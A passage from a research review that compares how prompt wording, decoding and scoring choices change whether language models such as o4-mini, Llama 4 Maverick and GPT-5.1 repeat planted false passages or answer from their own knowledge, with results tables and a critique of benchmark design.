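When the prompt changed from the baseline to Verify, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, started giving the planted answer on 976 of 1,825 questions about events before its training cutoff and stopped giving it on 6. The net change was Δ = 100 × 970/1,825 = 53.2 points. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden had picked as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the baseline prompt but gave the passage's false answer, Julian Castro, under Verify. The planted-answer rate rose in all five models tested on these events, by 6 to 10 points in three and by 32 in GPT-5.1.

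Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini had answered 707 of those 976 items correctly. With another prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, it again answered 611 of the 707 correctly. For most of these items, then, o4-mini could still produce the fact, and whether it did depended on the instructions.

Verify also made o4-mini less accurate when the passage was true, lowering its score from 85.8% to 64.2%. Most of the lost answers became abstentions. On 195 questions, the model answered correctly with either passage under the baseline prompt, but under Verify it followed the false passage and abstained when given the true one. Asking the model to check the passage evidently did not make it good at telling true passages from false ones.

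To find out which part of Verify causes the increase, Lai and Huang compared four prompts on 902 questions about events after the models' cutoffs. The prompts differ in which source has priority and whether the model should assess the passage. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer.

| Model | Own knowledge first (baseline) | Own knowledge first, with weighing | Passage first | Passage first, with checking (Verify) |
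|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 69.0% | 97.3% | 95.6% |

Giving the passage priority raised the rate of false answers for both o4-mini and Llama, and adding the check lowered it. For o4-mini, priority added 15.1 points and the check removed 1.8. For Llama, priority added 6.0 points and the check removed 17.5. Compared with baseline, Verify, which combines the two, therefore raised o4-mini's rate by 13.3 points and lowered Llama's by 11.5.

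The effect of asking a model to check also depends on which source has priority, and the pattern differs between models. When o4-mini's own knowledge had priority, the request to weigh the passage lowered its rate by 13.3 points, compared with 1.8 points when the passage had priority. For Llama, the same request raised the rate by 1.3 points when the model's own knowledge had priority and lowered it by 17.5 points when the passage did.

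As Lai and Huang acknowledge, the prompts also differ in other wording. One difference that seems especially important is what they tell the model to do when the passage is inadequate. The prompt that puts the passage first without a check lets the model fall back on its own knowledge, while Verify tells it to abstain. Across all the post-cutoff questions, Llama dropped 242 planted answers when moving from the baseline to Verify, and 239 of them became abstentions. Some of the apparent benefit of checking may therefore come from the instruction to abstain.

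The choice of questions limits the comparison too. Without a passage, the models answered only 1% to 10% of the post-cutoff questions correctly, so the passage could rarely contradict a correct memory. Lai and Huang did not run all four prompts on the earlier events, where the 53-point increase occurred. Priority is the more likely cause of that increase as well, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

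### Which changes should change the answer

Some changes of wording alter what the user is asking for, and a good model should respond to them. Sun and colleagues make this explicit by using the same conflict in several tasks. In one item, the model believes that most people in the Indian village of Kodimunai work in fishing, while the passage says that many work in IT, medicine and trading. The expected answer depends on the task:

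| Task | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question |
| Passage only | Choose IT, medicine and trading |
| Own knowledge only | Choose fishing |
| Both sources | Give both answers |
| Two conflicting passages, as from a search | Give both answers |

When the instruction changes from "passage only" to "own knowledge only", the model is right to change its answer. The drop from 100% to 6% in Jeripity Venkata's test therefore suggests that GPT-5.5 followed its instructions, and DeepSeek's much smaller drop suggests that it often didn't. Neither result is evidence that a model's preference between memory and context is unstable.

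Sun and colleagues score models by whether they give the answer the task calls for. When GPT-5.2 had to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it, and 71.8% with an implausible one, such as a claim that a dance party had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The instruction stayed the same, so the 55-point drop with the plausible passage is a failure to follow it.

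This result looks much worse than GPT-5.5's near-total resistance under a similar instruction, but the two studies tested different models and constructed the conflicts differently. Sun and colleagues used passages that supported a second answer the source data listed as acceptable. Jeripity Venkata used one sentence with a randomly chosen name of the right kind and warned the models that it might be wrong.

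Other changes to the prompt leave the task the same. "Poland's capital is" and "The capital of Poland is" call for the same answer, and adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells gives no reason to change it. The forcefulness of an instruction should not matter either. Sun and colleagues worded an instruction in three ways, ranging from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". From the mildest wording to the strongest, Mistral-7B's average score rose from 45.7 to 49.5, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. When changes like these alter a rate, a result from one wording may not hold for another.

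Many prompts fall between these cases. "Of course" can signal a correction, and "New source disagrees" gives the model information about the evidence. Verify is also ambiguous. A model that gives the planted answer has arguably followed the instruction to put the passage first, but the prompt also lets it use its own knowledge to catch obvious contradictions. FutureBench counts the planted answer as false under every prompt. That standard is right for someone who wants true answers, but it can't distinguish a model that was misled from one that followed its instructions. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by specifying the expected answer before they compare wordings.

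### Wording effects beside decoding and scoring

The table sets some of the largest wording effects beside effects of decoding, scoring and item selection from the earlier discussions.

| What changed | Model and items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Qwen3-14B, capitals | Parametric answers: 0% → 95% |
| Instruction about which source to use | GPT-5.5, 100 PopQA items | Contextual answers, others left out: 100% → 6% |
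| CK-PLUG decoding, from one extreme setting to the other | Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | Parametric share: 10% → 72% |
| Baseline prompt to Verify | o4-mini, events before its cutoff | Planted answers: 34% → 87% |
| Document after the model's own reply | Claude Sonnet 4.6, PopQA | Contextual answers: 99% → 85% |
| Free text to candidate scoring | Pythia-1.4B, capitals | Parametric answers: 39% → 53% |
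| All facts to correctly recalled facts only | Llama 4 Maverick, PopQA | Contextual answers: 70% → 57% |

The rows do not form a ranking, because most come from the model that showed the largest effect, and another model could reorder them. For example, Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly more contextual answers after its own reply than after a reminder, while GPT-5.5 gave far fewer. Some percentages also leave out other answers, so they don't all measure the same thing.

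When a benchmark asks different questions about real and invented documents, the questions alone can produce a gap in results between the two. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, criticize an earlier benchmark for this and argue that the choice of questions could account for the whole difference it reported. Their own test asks the same questions about a real document and a version with invented names and numbers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, likewise keep the question fixed while they remove the key information from its passage. No study discussed here applies this kind of pairing to wording, decoding and scoring together.

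The 31-model study offers the closest comparison of wording and scoring method, because it varied both on questions about capitals. For Pythia-12B, the parametric rate differed by 5 points between free text and candidate scoring, and by 90 points across the five wordings. Wording clearly mattered more for that model, although part of the 90-point difference may come from phrases such as "Of course" that change the meaning. The GPT-2 models' rates differed by only 7 to 16 points across the same wordings, so the scoring method could matter just as much for them.
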